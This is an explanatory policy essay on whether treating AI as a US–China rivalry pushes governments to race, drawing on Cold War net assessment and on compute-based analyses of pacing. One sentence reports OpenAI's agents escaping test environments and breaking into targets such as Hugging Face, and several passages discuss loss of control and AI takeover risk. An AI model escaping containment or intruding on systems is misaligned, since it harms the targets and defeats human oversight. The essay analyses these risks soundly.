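# Does Treating AI as a Strategic Competition Push Governments to Race?

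## What is competitive strategy, and how does it differ from a race?

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence, and many officials and defense planners in Washington treat it as part of a long rivalry between the two countries. They compare chips, engineers, power supply and armed forces to see where each side is strong or weak. Critics argue that this habit pushes governments to move faster and less carefully, although an AI system that escaped human control would harm both countries, whichever had built it. Defenders answer that a government that knows where it is ahead also knows where it can wait. The two camps often misunderstand each other because they use "competition" and "race" to mean several different things. Most of these meanings predate AI and come from American planning against the Soviet Union.

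*Net assessment* is a comparison of two rivals' strengths, weaknesses and trends over many years. It is meant to diagnose the competition, not to prescribe a policy. A table of troops, tanks and missiles is not a net assessment, because it leaves out geography, bases, supply lines and the habits of the organizations that hold the weapons. A planner who has only the table knows little about what one side's forces could do to the other's.

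*Competitive strategy* is a plan that sets one's lasting strengths against a rival's lasting weaknesses over a long peacetime rivalry. The Alexander Hamilton Society's *Competitive Strategies for the Twenty-First Century* puts the time scale at several decades. Such a plan depends on finding an *asymmetry*, a difference in resources, costs, habits or goals that one rival can exploit. The idea draws heavily on business. Shishko (1979), in *Long-term military competition, past, present, and future*, compared the Defense Department to a firm with competitors, which must decide what to produce as well as how to produce it cheaply.

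### Marshall's framework of 1972

Andrew Marshall worked the idea out for nuclear forces. In 1968 he became director of strategic studies at RAND, a research organization in California that did much of its work for the US Air Force. *New Competitive Strategies Tools and Methodologies* (Andre 1990), a review for the Pentagon, traces Marshall's thinking to an interest in how large organizations really behave and to the work on business strategy then under way at Harvard Business School.

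His report *Long-Term Competition with the Soviets* followed in April 1972. Its summary, available in German as RAND's *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets* (1972), starts from the belief that the United States was in an extended arms competition that would continue whatever the outcome of the arms-limitation talks then under way with Moscow. Marshall thought the competition was largely unavoidable but that the United States could influence its character, partly through arms-control agreements and more through its own behavior.

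The report responded to the loss of American strategic superiority. The Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in the size of its strategic forces and, as far as anyone could compare the figures, in spending on them. It was also closing the gap in military research. Until then the United States could try to lead in every technology it thought important, but Marshall wrote that it now had to try to lead in fewer. He wanted planners to ask what it costs to lead in a field and what it costs to follow, where the United States would benefit from letting the Soviets go first, and where new research might open an advantage. Otherwise the country might run out of money to compete by preparing for every conceivable Soviet move, however improbable.

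This way of thinking conflicted with a popular theory of arms races. Many supporters of arms control believed that a new weapon on the American or Soviet side soon led to a matching weapon on the other. On that theory, restraint by one side should lead to restraint by the other. Marshall judged the theory either demonstrably false or highly doubtful. According to the RAND summary, almost all of the more serious classified studies suggested that the interactions were slower and far more complicated. Budgets leave little room for change in the short run. Many organizations with conflicting aims also take part in each decision, which delays and weakens any response to the rival's actions.

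Readers without a security clearance had to take those studies on trust, but the makeup of the Soviet forces offers some support for them. Marshall and a RAND colleague, Joseph Loftus, had examined long-term trends in Soviet military spending and concluded that the German invasion had left Soviet leaders disposed to spend heavily on defending their own air space and on nuclear weapons of regional range, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), an American defense think tank. Air defense was a separate service with a preeminent place in the Soviet military. The ground forces, which had little interest in intercontinental strikes, controlled the strategic missiles at first. American analysts who expected Moscow to copy the American bomber fleet were wrong because the Soviets were focused first on their own region, according to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic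 Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022).

If the link between the two forces was this loose, the Soviet Union would not necessarily match either an American build-up or American restraint. A good competitor, Marshall wrote, does not let its opponent acquire the means to destroy hardened targets, such as missile silos, while forgoing them itself in the hope that the opponent will follow. He also expected his framework to help answer people who opposed weapons programs solely for the sake of arms-race stability. But his own list of likely American goals included stability, along with staying within arms-control agreements, lowering the chance of accidental war and limiting the spread of nuclear material. He objected to letting any one goal override the rest.

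### Bombers against radars

The standard example of exploiting an asymmetry is the American bomber. Soviet leaders had a very long border to protect, an air-defense service with a strong claim on the budget, and memories of the German invasion in 1941. Three authors at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA) in Washington argue that the B-1 bomber imposed disproportionate costs on the Soviet military, because Moscow spent money on air defenses that it would otherwise have spent on offensive weapons.

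A hypothetical example shows how competitive strategy differs from trying to outbuild a rival. Suppose the United States spends 10 more units of money on missiles and the Soviet Union does the same. Both are poorer, each faces more missiles than before, and the balance between them has not changed. Now suppose the United States spends the 10 units on bombers instead, and the Soviet Union moves 20 units from its missile budget to radars and interceptors. The United States has spent the same amount as in the first case but faces fewer missiles.

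The bomber strategy still counts on a Soviet reaction. This is consistent with Marshall's attack on the lockstep theory, since he denied that rivals mirror each other but not that they respond. A planner who knows Soviet habits expects the Soviets to respond to bombers by building radars. According to Andre, Pentagon planners later adopted the working rule that the most effective move prompts the opponent to respond in keeping with its own values and interests, since such a response is the easiest to predict.

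How well this worked is less certain than its advocates suggest. The stronger the Soviet habit of buying air defenses, the more of them Moscow would have bought even without the B-1. Andre quotes Marshall himself as saying of the earlier cases he knew that "little staff work was done, little detailed analysis". The people involved thought the payoff was almost self-evident, and at most they made rough estimates of what each side would spend.

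A competitive strategy can also look like a race. The Heritage Foundation's *The Competitive Strategies Concept* gives the example of stealth aircraft, which could make Soviet radars nearly useless and to which Moscow had no cheap or easy answer. The asymmetry there is a technological lead, and a country that relies on such a lead has a constant reason to hurry to keep it, even if its planners never think in terms of a finish line. Other uses of the method involve no hurry. The Strategic Studies Institute, a US Army research body, published a book that applies it to stopping the spread of weapons, a goal that outbuilding a rival would do little to advance.

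The Pentagon's version also allowed for not competing. Its planners recognized four situations. In the first three, the United States leads and must invest to keep its lead, neither side leads and the United States must hold its own, or the opponent leads and the United States must compete from weakness. The fourth, in the words Andre reports, is that "Sometimes the U.S. will not compete." Defenders of competitive analysis in AI rely heavily on this last possibility.

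### The Office of Net Assessment

Marshall spent most of his career running the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which made net assessment a profession, and he directed it until January 2015. The office dates from 1973. On March 29 of that year, the White House told the secretaries of state and defense and the director of central intelligence that President Nixon wanted a series of national net assessments, in the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 178* (1973). Andrew Krepinevich, who worked in the office and also led the CSBA study that cites the B-1 as an example, describes its task in an article for CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. The office gave the secretary of defense independent assessments of the military competition with the Soviet Union, covering where it stood, how it was changing, where each side had the advantage, and what problems and opportunities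 lay ahead. It typically looked twenty or thirty years ahead, and it paid outside contractors for much of its research.

Few people read the office's assessments. The office was small and often secretive, and it wrote mainly for the defense secretary, then for other senior officials, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025). Its influence depended on who was secretary. Donald Rumsfeld relied on Marshall, but others relied on him less. Unlike a speech or a headline, an assessment could change policy only by persuading a handful of people.

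In 1986 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger announced a Competitive Strategies Initiative to spread the method through the whole department. Andre recounts that when Weinberger's staff asked the armed services which of their programs supported the initiative, one service replied that its current budget plan was "a competitive strategy". The reply shows how an organization can apply the term to whatever it already meant to do. By January 1989 the initiative had essentially ceased to function.

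Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed on March 13, 2025. His memo, which Breaking Defense obtained for *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025), reassigned all the employees and cancelled related contracts. *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* (Bertuca, 2025) reported the same day that the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department would rebuild the office to fit its strategic priorities. Parnell cited accountability, efficiency and a focus on the most pressing security challenges, but RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, attributes the closure at least partly to politics. It points to a Pentagon social-media post of March 14 that accused the office of a part in the "Russian collusion hoax". Hegseth restored the office in October 2025, with a smaller budget.

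### Four things that share a vocabulary

Arguments about AI and rivalry mix up a diagnosis, a strategy, a way of speaking in public and a slogan. The examples in the table are invented, and "compute" means the computing power used to train and run AI systems.

| | What it is | An example for AI | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | A net assessment of both sides | Country A has more compute; country B builds power plants faster | What either country should do |
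| Strategy | A plan that uses the asymmetries in the diagnosis | A invests in chips and lets B lead in robots | How fast A should go in any one field |
| Competitive framing in public speech | A description of AI mainly as a contest between states | "AI is the great contest of our time between A and B" | Whether the contest has an end, and whether speed decides it |
| Race framing | The narrower claim that the contest has a finish line and the fastest side wins | "Whoever gets there first wins" | Very little, for anyone who believes it |

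Race framing fits poorly with the tradition that Marshall founded. He saw the competition with the Soviet Union as "essentially endless", in Andre's paraphrase, and Pentagon planners assumed that "All advantages are only temporary." A runner near the finish line can sensibly use all their remaining energy, but a government that expects to compete for another thirty years has to keep resources in reserve and has reason to care about accidents. The belief that AI has a finish line, perhaps because the first system able to improve itself would put its owner permanently ahead, is therefore a claim about the technology, and comparing two countries' present strengths can't establish it.

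In practice, though, the four are not as separate as they are on paper, as Marshall's own report shows. Besides studies of the competition and a strategy for it, the RAND summary recommends arguing that the competition is inevitable and stresses the need to convince a wider public of this. It also recommends carefully worded statements of American goals, partly to counter people who would emphasize only one or a few of them. So the founding document of the careful approach already contained a plan for public persuasion. This gives some support to critics who suspect that a diagnosis of rivalry rarely remains only a diagnosis.

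### Racing, and the chain of causes

*Racing* means speeding up AI development, cutting safety measures or refusing mutual limits because a rival might get ahead. Signs of faster development include larger budgets, quicker permits for data centers and shorter gaps between models. Signs of weaker safety measures include a government dropping a testing rule or a company shortening its checks before release. Signs of refusing mutual limits include a government turning down talks or staying out of an agreement that would also bind its rival. The opposite of racing is *restraint*, which means developing or deploying AI less, or more slowly, than one could. One form of restraint is *pacing*, which means deliberately running the most advanced AI development below its maximum speed without stopping it.

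The word "because" makes the definition hard to apply. A budget can grow because the technology has become more useful, and a government can drop a safety rule because it thought the rule was badly written, rather than because of a rival. Export controls, which legally limit foreign sales of advanced chips, chip-making tools or access to computing power, are also hard to classify. They slow the rival down without speeding anyone up, so they are not racing by themselves, though they may make it harder to negotiate mutual limits.

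Critics of competitive framing describe a chain of causes. Leaders, experts or journalists describe AI as a contest between states. Officials who hear this come to believe that their rival is close behind, that falling behind would be disastrous, or that the rival would never keep an agreement. Those beliefs lead them to adopt policies they would otherwise have rejected, and the policies change how fast companies and laboratories develop AI and how carefully they test it.

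Any step in this chain can fail. Officials may repeat the language without believing it, because talking about a rival is a good way to win votes and money. They may believe it but fail to act because, as Marshall argued, budgets are fixed and governments contain many organizations with conflicting aims. Or they may change policy but development may continue at much the same speed, because it is limited by the supply of chips, electricity and skilled people. Evidence for one step is therefore not evidence for the whole chain. For example, an experiment can show that race language changes people's opinions without showing that any model came out sooner.

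The link between competitive language and racing may also have other explanations. An official who already wants a larger budget may use the language of competition to justify it, in which case the policy goal came before the framing. A real advance by a rival can prompt both alarmed speech and extra spending, without either causing the other. Private companies also have commercial reasons to hurry. A company that releases a model early to avoid losing customers to a domestic competitor would do so even if China had no AI industry.

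## How could a rivalry framing push a government to race?

Critics warned about race language well before ChatGPT. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished a real race between countries and companies to build AI from talk of a race, which could do damage by itself. Either could tempt developers to cut corners on safety or raise the risk of conflict. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethics guidelines, drew on their paper to warn that people who believe they are in a race treat ethical considerations as obstacles.

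Critics have offered at least three explanations of how a rivalry framing could push a government to race, and they often fail to distinguish them. Analysts who compare only the two sides' positions may overlook a disaster that would hurt both. Officials who count every Chinese gain as an American loss may dismiss any agreement with China. And people in a hurry can present safety rules as handicaps. These explanations rest on different premises, so a good reply to one may not answer the others.

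### A comparison with no place for shared harm

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) identifies three dangers in a contest to build AI far more intelligent than people. The United States could lose the contest, or the contest could provoke a war, and strategists know both dangers from earlier arms races. The third danger, which is new, is that nobody would control the winning system. Losing control of an AI system is a *shared catastrophic risk*, meaning a danger that harms both rivals whoever causes it.

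Critics of the rivalry framing argue that a comparison of two rivals measures only the differences between them, so a disaster that ruins both countries doesn't change it. Officials who judge a policy by its effect on this comparison, the critics say, will count the advantage it gives them over the rival but miss the danger it adds for everyone. They will therefore choose more speed and less caution than if they counted both.

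Suppose a government can gain six months on its rival by shortening its safety tests, but doing so raises the chance of a disaster for both countries from 1 percent to 3 percent. If the government looks only at its position relative to its rival, it will count the six months but not the added risk, because that risk is the same for both countries. The rival has the same incentive to shorten its tests. If both do so, neither gains time on the other, and the chance of disaster has been raised once by each government.

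Paul Triolo, who studies Chinese technology policy, describes a shift in Washington that fits this pattern in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. He recalls that in 2021 and 2022 researchers were looking for ways to prevent the misuse of advanced AI in general. Their concern then narrowed to China, and the goal changed from preventing misuse to slowing China down while helping American companies move ahead. This is one observer's account, and Triolo is a critic of the resulting policy.

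Defenders of competitive analysis answer that the method allows analysts to list shared risk as a separate item. Marshall's own list of American goals in 1972 included lowering the chance of accidental war. Listing shared risk would change some conclusions. If an accident in a Chinese laboratory could ruin the United States, then good Chinese safety research is an American interest. Governments have acted on this reasoning before. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization. A planner who cared only about relative strength would have had no reason to share it.

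This answer rebuts the claim that comparing rivals necessarily hides the dangers they share, but it does not show that officials who see those dangers will give them much weight. For example, Arbel and Tokson's *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who ordered the use of AI in a range of military systems, as saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose goals do not quite match those of its users.

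In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang fear the same choice on a larger scale. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. An extra row in a table would not stop an official who reasons this way, because the official already knows about the disaster but thinks losing to the rival would be about as bad.

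### Why cooperation can look naive

Suppose that whatever helps China hurts the United States by the same amount. China will sign an agreement only if it expects to benefit. Any agreement that China is willing to sign must therefore harm the United States, whatever its terms, and an American who proposes one is naive at best.

In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI rules at a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The head of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, said that lawmakers who wanted more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. Evidently,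 such zero-sum language doesn't stop an official from preparing to negotiate, because within about a week the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the US and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent in the lead.

If both countries would lose from a runaway AI system, an agreement that makes one less likely helps both, so the premise that one country's gain is the other's loss is false for shared catastrophic risks. Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, criticize race framing in particular. They argue that common safety standards, measured pacing and agreements on military AI become inconceivable when the only question is who crosses the finish line first. Someone who expects a long competition without a finish line need not rule out these measures.

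### The security dilemma

Governments that want to cooperate may still frighten each other. In a *security dilemma*, steps one state takes to be safer make its rival less safe and provoke a response. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who gave the best-known account of the dilemma in 1978, expected it to be worst when attacking is easier than defending and when preparations for attack and defense look alike.

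Offensive and defensive preparations with AI are hard to tell apart. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, applies Jervis's idea to AI in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), a RAND collection. Analysts could count missiles, but much of the progress in AI lies in data, private code and computing clusters that outsiders can't easily inspect. Governments that can't tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive tend to assume it is meant for attack.

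Arbel and Tokson think that race language "manufactures" a security dilemma. American officials who believe they are in a race speed up AI development, which gives Chinese officials a reason to fear them. China then spends more, and the Americans take the spending as proof that they were right. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which tougher American measures against Chinese AI lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. But that example concerns restrictions on technology, which China would have reason to resent however American officials talked.

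Whether firmness makes matters worse depends on what the rival wants. Jervis described two opposing models in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the *spiral model*, both states mainly want to be safe, but each mistakes the other's precautions for aggression. Threats and build-ups then provoke the hostility they were meant to prevent, so the remedy is reassurance. In the *deterrence model*, the rival wants to expand and is looking for signs of weakness. Concessions invite further demands, so the remedy is firmness. Supporters of the spiral model often cite the lead-up to the First World War, and supporters of the deterrence model the appeasement of Hitler.

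Jervis did not think either model was right in general. Following either one works well with one kind of rival but is dangerous with the other, and a rival's intentions are hard to read. China might build a huge data center because it fears the American lead or because it hopes to dominate its neighbors. Critics of race framing mostly reason from the spiral model. Vice President JD Vance was closer to the deterrence model when he worried that pausing for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI.

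### Is the framing only a symptom?

If China is trying to overtake the United States, then calling it a rival describes an existing rivalry. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh partly accepted this from the start, writing that race rhetoric also reflected real shifts in strategy, as companies competed for scarce researchers and China announced its ambition to lead the world in AI. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers.

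In a passage from *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. He reasoned that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, yet almost all the people promoting the stronger versions of the story were in the West. Many of them also stood to gain from it through investment or looser regulation.

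That paper questions the idea of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or outperform people at most cognitive tasks, rather than rivalry in general. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, write in The Wire China that they doubt such a race exists. They found that China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority and were more interested in spreading AI through the economy. They do accept that competition between the two countries is inevitable for now.

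Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not obviously behave as if it were racing to superintelligence. But they rely partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also helped write the paper on which the Transformer article is based, so the critics' agreement is weaker evidence than the number of publications suggests. The agreement is also limited. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, is as hostile to race framing as any of them but finds that Chinese leaders, too, describe AI as a contest between great powers.

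Defenders of the framing are right that American language did not create the rivalry from nothing, and critics who call the rivalry a fiction claim too much. But a rivalry can be real without having a finish line, and cooperating with a real rival is not necessarily naive. The United States shared with the Soviet Union what it knew about securing nuclear weapons, even though the two were rivals. So if the framing is a symptom of the rivalry, that limits the critics' claim but does not refute it.

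Some critics no longer rely on the claim that the race is fictional. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), from the Bennett School of Public Policy, collects essays by British experts against the arms-race metaphor. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, they think the framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling. Evidence that China is racing doesn't refute this argument, but the argument is hard to test. If China speeds up next year, believers in the spiral model will blame American talk, while believers in the deterrence model will say the talk was a fair warning.

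Some good reasons to doubt an AI agreement have nothing to do with framing. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the RAND collection, argue that the civilian and military uses of AI are so closely integrated, and often so alike, that inspectors would have to look into each country's military and economic secrets to check compliance. That would be an obstacle even for two governments that trusted each other's intentions. An official who expects talks to fail may be thinking of this problem rather than the rivalry.

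### Safety rules as handicaps

Urgency gives people an argument against rules even when they say nothing about China's intentions. Abiri, a law professor, calls the result the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country has to give up safety oversight in order to win the AI race. His summary of the attitude is "win first, tidy up later." He sets aside whether the race metaphor is apt and asks whether giving up the rules would make a country safer, which he thinks depends on three assumptions:

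- A country that gets ahead will stay ahead long enough for the lead to matter.
- Safety rules slow developers down substantially.
- The extra speed adds more to national security than the missing safeguards take away.

Anyone who accepts all three should conclude that even a sensible safety rule may not be worth the delay, because the country can't get back the months it loses. Talk of winners and losers makes those months seem more valuable. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* argues that such talk amplifies people's fear of being left behind or dominated.

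Abiri rejects all three assumptions. On the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems had shrunk from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Arbel and Tokson explain how leaders help followers catch up. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering. The company revealed little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked and was worth pursuing. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model.

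Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that countries have kept their leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. They say AI that improves itself might also give a country a lasting lead, since each improvement might make the next one easier, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let competitors catch up. This forecast is the least secure part of their case because nobody has yet seen the technology at full strength.

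Abiri's evidence that rules do not slow innovation is also mixed. He reports that companies find clear rules helpful, and he argues that environmental standards helped produce electric-car makers such as Tesla and BYD. But a requirement to test a finished model for three months before release can delay its release by up to three months. His case is stronger on the third assumption, because a country can accept some delay if an untested system would make it less safe.

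Companies have cited competition with China to oppose many kinds of rules, in disputes that have little in common apart from the companies' interest in the outcome. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, according to Abiri. OpenAI has argued that rules on the use of copyrighted material would hurt the United States in the race with China, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025). In 2024 a website with funding from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer.

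AI companies can also use the rivalry framing to seek government money. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing a critical asset for American AI firms because it earns them government support. Transformer cites a *New Yorker* report that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Transformer acknowledges that other advocates of the race story sincerely believe it.

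However, race framing can be used to support opposite policies. Anthropic has called for tighter export controls on chips so that China does not build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Both companies describe the same contest, so the framing can't explain their disagreement, which probably has more to do with their businesses or their beliefs about AGI.

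### Would companies hurry anyway?

American AI companies would have plenty of reasons to move quickly even without competition from China. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that the race to AGI is under way, but among American companies. In the RAND collection, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, gives evidence of the pressure to move quickly. As of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. Outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage attributes the change partly to better procedures and partly to tighter competition.

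This reply works against the claim that framing China as a rival explains the speed of AI development. It is less effective against the claim that the framing stops governments from slowing development. A testing rule that binds every American developer puts none of them far behind another, so companies can't make a strong case against it by citing domestic competition. But the rule might help competitors abroad, so an appeal to China is most useful to a company when a government is considering a rule for the whole industry.

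Race framing may thus matter more because it discourages governments from restraining all AI companies at once than because it makes those companies hurry. Arbel and Tokson expect that without a policy of racing, developers would still compete but would take more time to test their systems, if only to avoid liability. Some officials would oppose safety rules anyway because they distrust regulation in general, and the critics do not show how many officials would change their minds if nobody mentioned China.

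### Kreps and Brundage on speed

Kreps disputes most critics' assumption that moving faster is more dangerous. She thinks wars and crises come more from uncertainty about what a rival can do and where its limits lie than from powerful technology. On her account, the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives, which she compares to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development, she argues, would shorten that period. Once AGI existed, leaders could use it to forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade or new sanctions, and so make fewer mistakes.

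In the next chapter of the collection, Brundage argues that speed is dangerous because developers in a hurry cut corners and leaders have less time to understand what is happening. He describes a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides escalate a clash before people can step in. He also fears that a government might attack first if it believed a rival's AI was about to neutralize its nuclear weapons. The superpowers needed a long time to develop the ideas and diplomacy that made the Cold War somewhat stable, but he thinks AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months.

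Part of this disagreement is about when advanced AI will arrive. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. There is much to gain from shortening two decades of uncertainty, but if only a few years remain, hurrying removes little uncertainty and leaves developers less time for testing. Rendall and colleagues report that estimates of the time until AGI have fallen quickly and that many people now expect it within a decade, which weakens Kreps's case.

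A bigger problem is that Kreps compares fast, open development with slow, secret development. She assumes that governments and leading companies can see enough of each other's test results and computing power to follow their progress. That openness might account for most of the advantage she sees in fast development, and a slow program could be open too. A race is more likely to be fast and secret. Kreps recognizes that a country that opens up while its rival hides could be at a disadvantage, and Rendall and colleagues expect racing to increase secrecy. Her argument also deals mainly with misunderstandings between governments, and seeing a rival rush to build an AI system would not protect anyone if the system escaped control.

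Kreps therefore gives a good reason to reject the blanket claim that speed is destabilizing. Her argument does not justify racing as governments are likely to practice it, and she does not say it does. She concludes that governments should move quickly but thoughtfully and treat AGI as shared infrastructure, and she criticizes the current description of the race as a hunt for a secret weapon that will belong to whoever finds it first.

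## Can comparing strengths show where restraint is affordable?

An official can accept that haste is dangerous and still fear that slowing down would hand the lead to China. Defenders of competitive analysis think comparing the United States with China can test that fear. They ask which American advantage matters most, how long it will last and how fast China could erase it. In their view, a government should hold back only where it would lose little or could win back what it lost. Marshall asked similar questions about Soviet technology in 1972.

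In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on a widely read blog, made an early version of the argument as applied to AI. It divided the contest into compute, models and applications. It estimated that the United States had ten times China's compute and that concrete safety demands would cost perhaps 1 or 2 percent. Taking 2 percent off that lead would still leave the United States with 9.8 times China's compute.

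By September 2026, the proposals were much more ambitious. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments and broken into several targets, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI then called for slower development. They worried about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build more capable successors and progress may become too fast for people to control.

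### Forethought's case for counting compute

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published by the research group Forethought, examines how much such a slowdown would weaken the United States in its rivalry with China. It assumes that pacing is wise on safety grounds and considers only national security. Under the pacing Parrack describes, companies might cap the compute they use for research while continuing to deploy the AI they already have.

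Parrack concludes that the United States can probably do this without losing its main advantage, which is compute. It has about nine times as much as China, a lead that Parrack measures in years. Its lead in research is only a few months. Slower research would shorten that lead but wouldn't change how much compute either country has.

The lead in models is hard to rely on. In July 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described Chinese advances that were putting pressure on American companies. Four months later, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. The compute ratio is uncertain too. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimates that the United States has roughly seven times China's compute and a six-to-nine-month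 lead in models.

Parrack expects extra compute to speed up research, though not in proportion. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks might make its research 1.9 times as fast when the two labs' models are equally good. The lab can run more experiments side by side, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The two figures fit a rule in which speed grows with the square root of compute:

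√3.5 ≈ 1.9

Under this rule, a lab needs four times the compute to double its speed, so it loses relatively little speed when it cuts its research compute. If the Chinese lab puts all its compute into research, the American lab could match its speed with 1 unit out of 3.5, or 29 percent, and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If the American lab used twice as much compute for research as the Chinese lab, or 57 percent of its total, it would work 1.4 times as fast.

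On the same figures, an American lab could slow to about 53 percent of its top speed and still keep level with its Chinese counterpart, so research that would take a year at full speed could take about 23 months. If speed grew only with the cube root of compute, the American lab's speed advantage would shrink to a factor of 1.5, and the same research could take no more than 18 months.

China could also pool its compute while American companies remained divided, an objection that Parrack raises. If four equal Chinese labs merged, they would have 4 units of compute against the American lab's 3.5, and the American lab would lose its advantage in speed.

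### Where the figure of 17 comes from

Compute also runs finished AI systems, and here Parrack thinks the American advantage could exceed nine to one. Let China's compute be 1 and America's 9. If China spends half of its compute on research, it has 0.5 left to run AI in its economy and armed forces. If one American lab matches that research, the United States has 8.5 left:

(9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 17

But Parrack writes that each leading American lab could match China's research, and the figure of 17 allows for only one. If *n* labs each spend 0.5, the result is (9 − 0.5*n*) / 0.5, or 18 − *n*. Four labs would leave the United States with 14 times as much compute for deployment as China, so the conclusion survives. The national ratio makes more difference than the number of labs, as these results of the same calculation show:

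| American compute for each unit in China | One US lab matches China's research | Two labs | Four labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 17 | 16 | 14 |
| 7 | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Much of the rise from 9 to 17 comes from assuming that China puts half its compute into research. If China put in a fifth and one American lab matched that amount, the ratio would be 11. Parrack treats 9 as something of a floor, and the ratio does stay at or above 9 as long as no more than nine American labs each match China's research compute.

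Parrack translates these ratios into "AI workers" and suggests that the United States could put several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker. That works if both sides' models are about equally good. Many weaker systems might be little help against a model that finds software flaws they can't. A compute ratio also doesn't show whether an advantage helps attack or defense, whether it works outside a benchmark, or whether it will survive the next model release, which are details Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks for when people speak of a lead in AI.

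Pacing might not slow progress at all. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and that a steadier pace might have avoided some of these delays. The evidence comes mainly from one company, and a slower program could have suffered some of the same failures. If Parrack is right, though, American companies would benefit from pacing even if China had no AI industry.

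### How much time the United States can buy alone

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and policy proposals, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on the compute ratio. Its *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) estimates that American models are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. The group thinks China would still need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because Chinese progress, much of which depends on American work, would slow too. Chinese companies use algorithms discovered in the United States, and they *distill* American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers.

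One of the group's proposals would make companies use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research with published results, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Another would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The government could relax such rules if Chinese dominance became imminent, so the group considers the loss recoverable. It also hopes that China, which has its own reasons to want safe AI, might adopt similar rules.

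As an illustration, the group supposes that development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Limits on risk that still kept the United States ahead of China might lower this to about 40 percent. By this reasoning, pacing development at home could remove much of the danger and still leave far more than any government would accept from an aircraft or a power plant.

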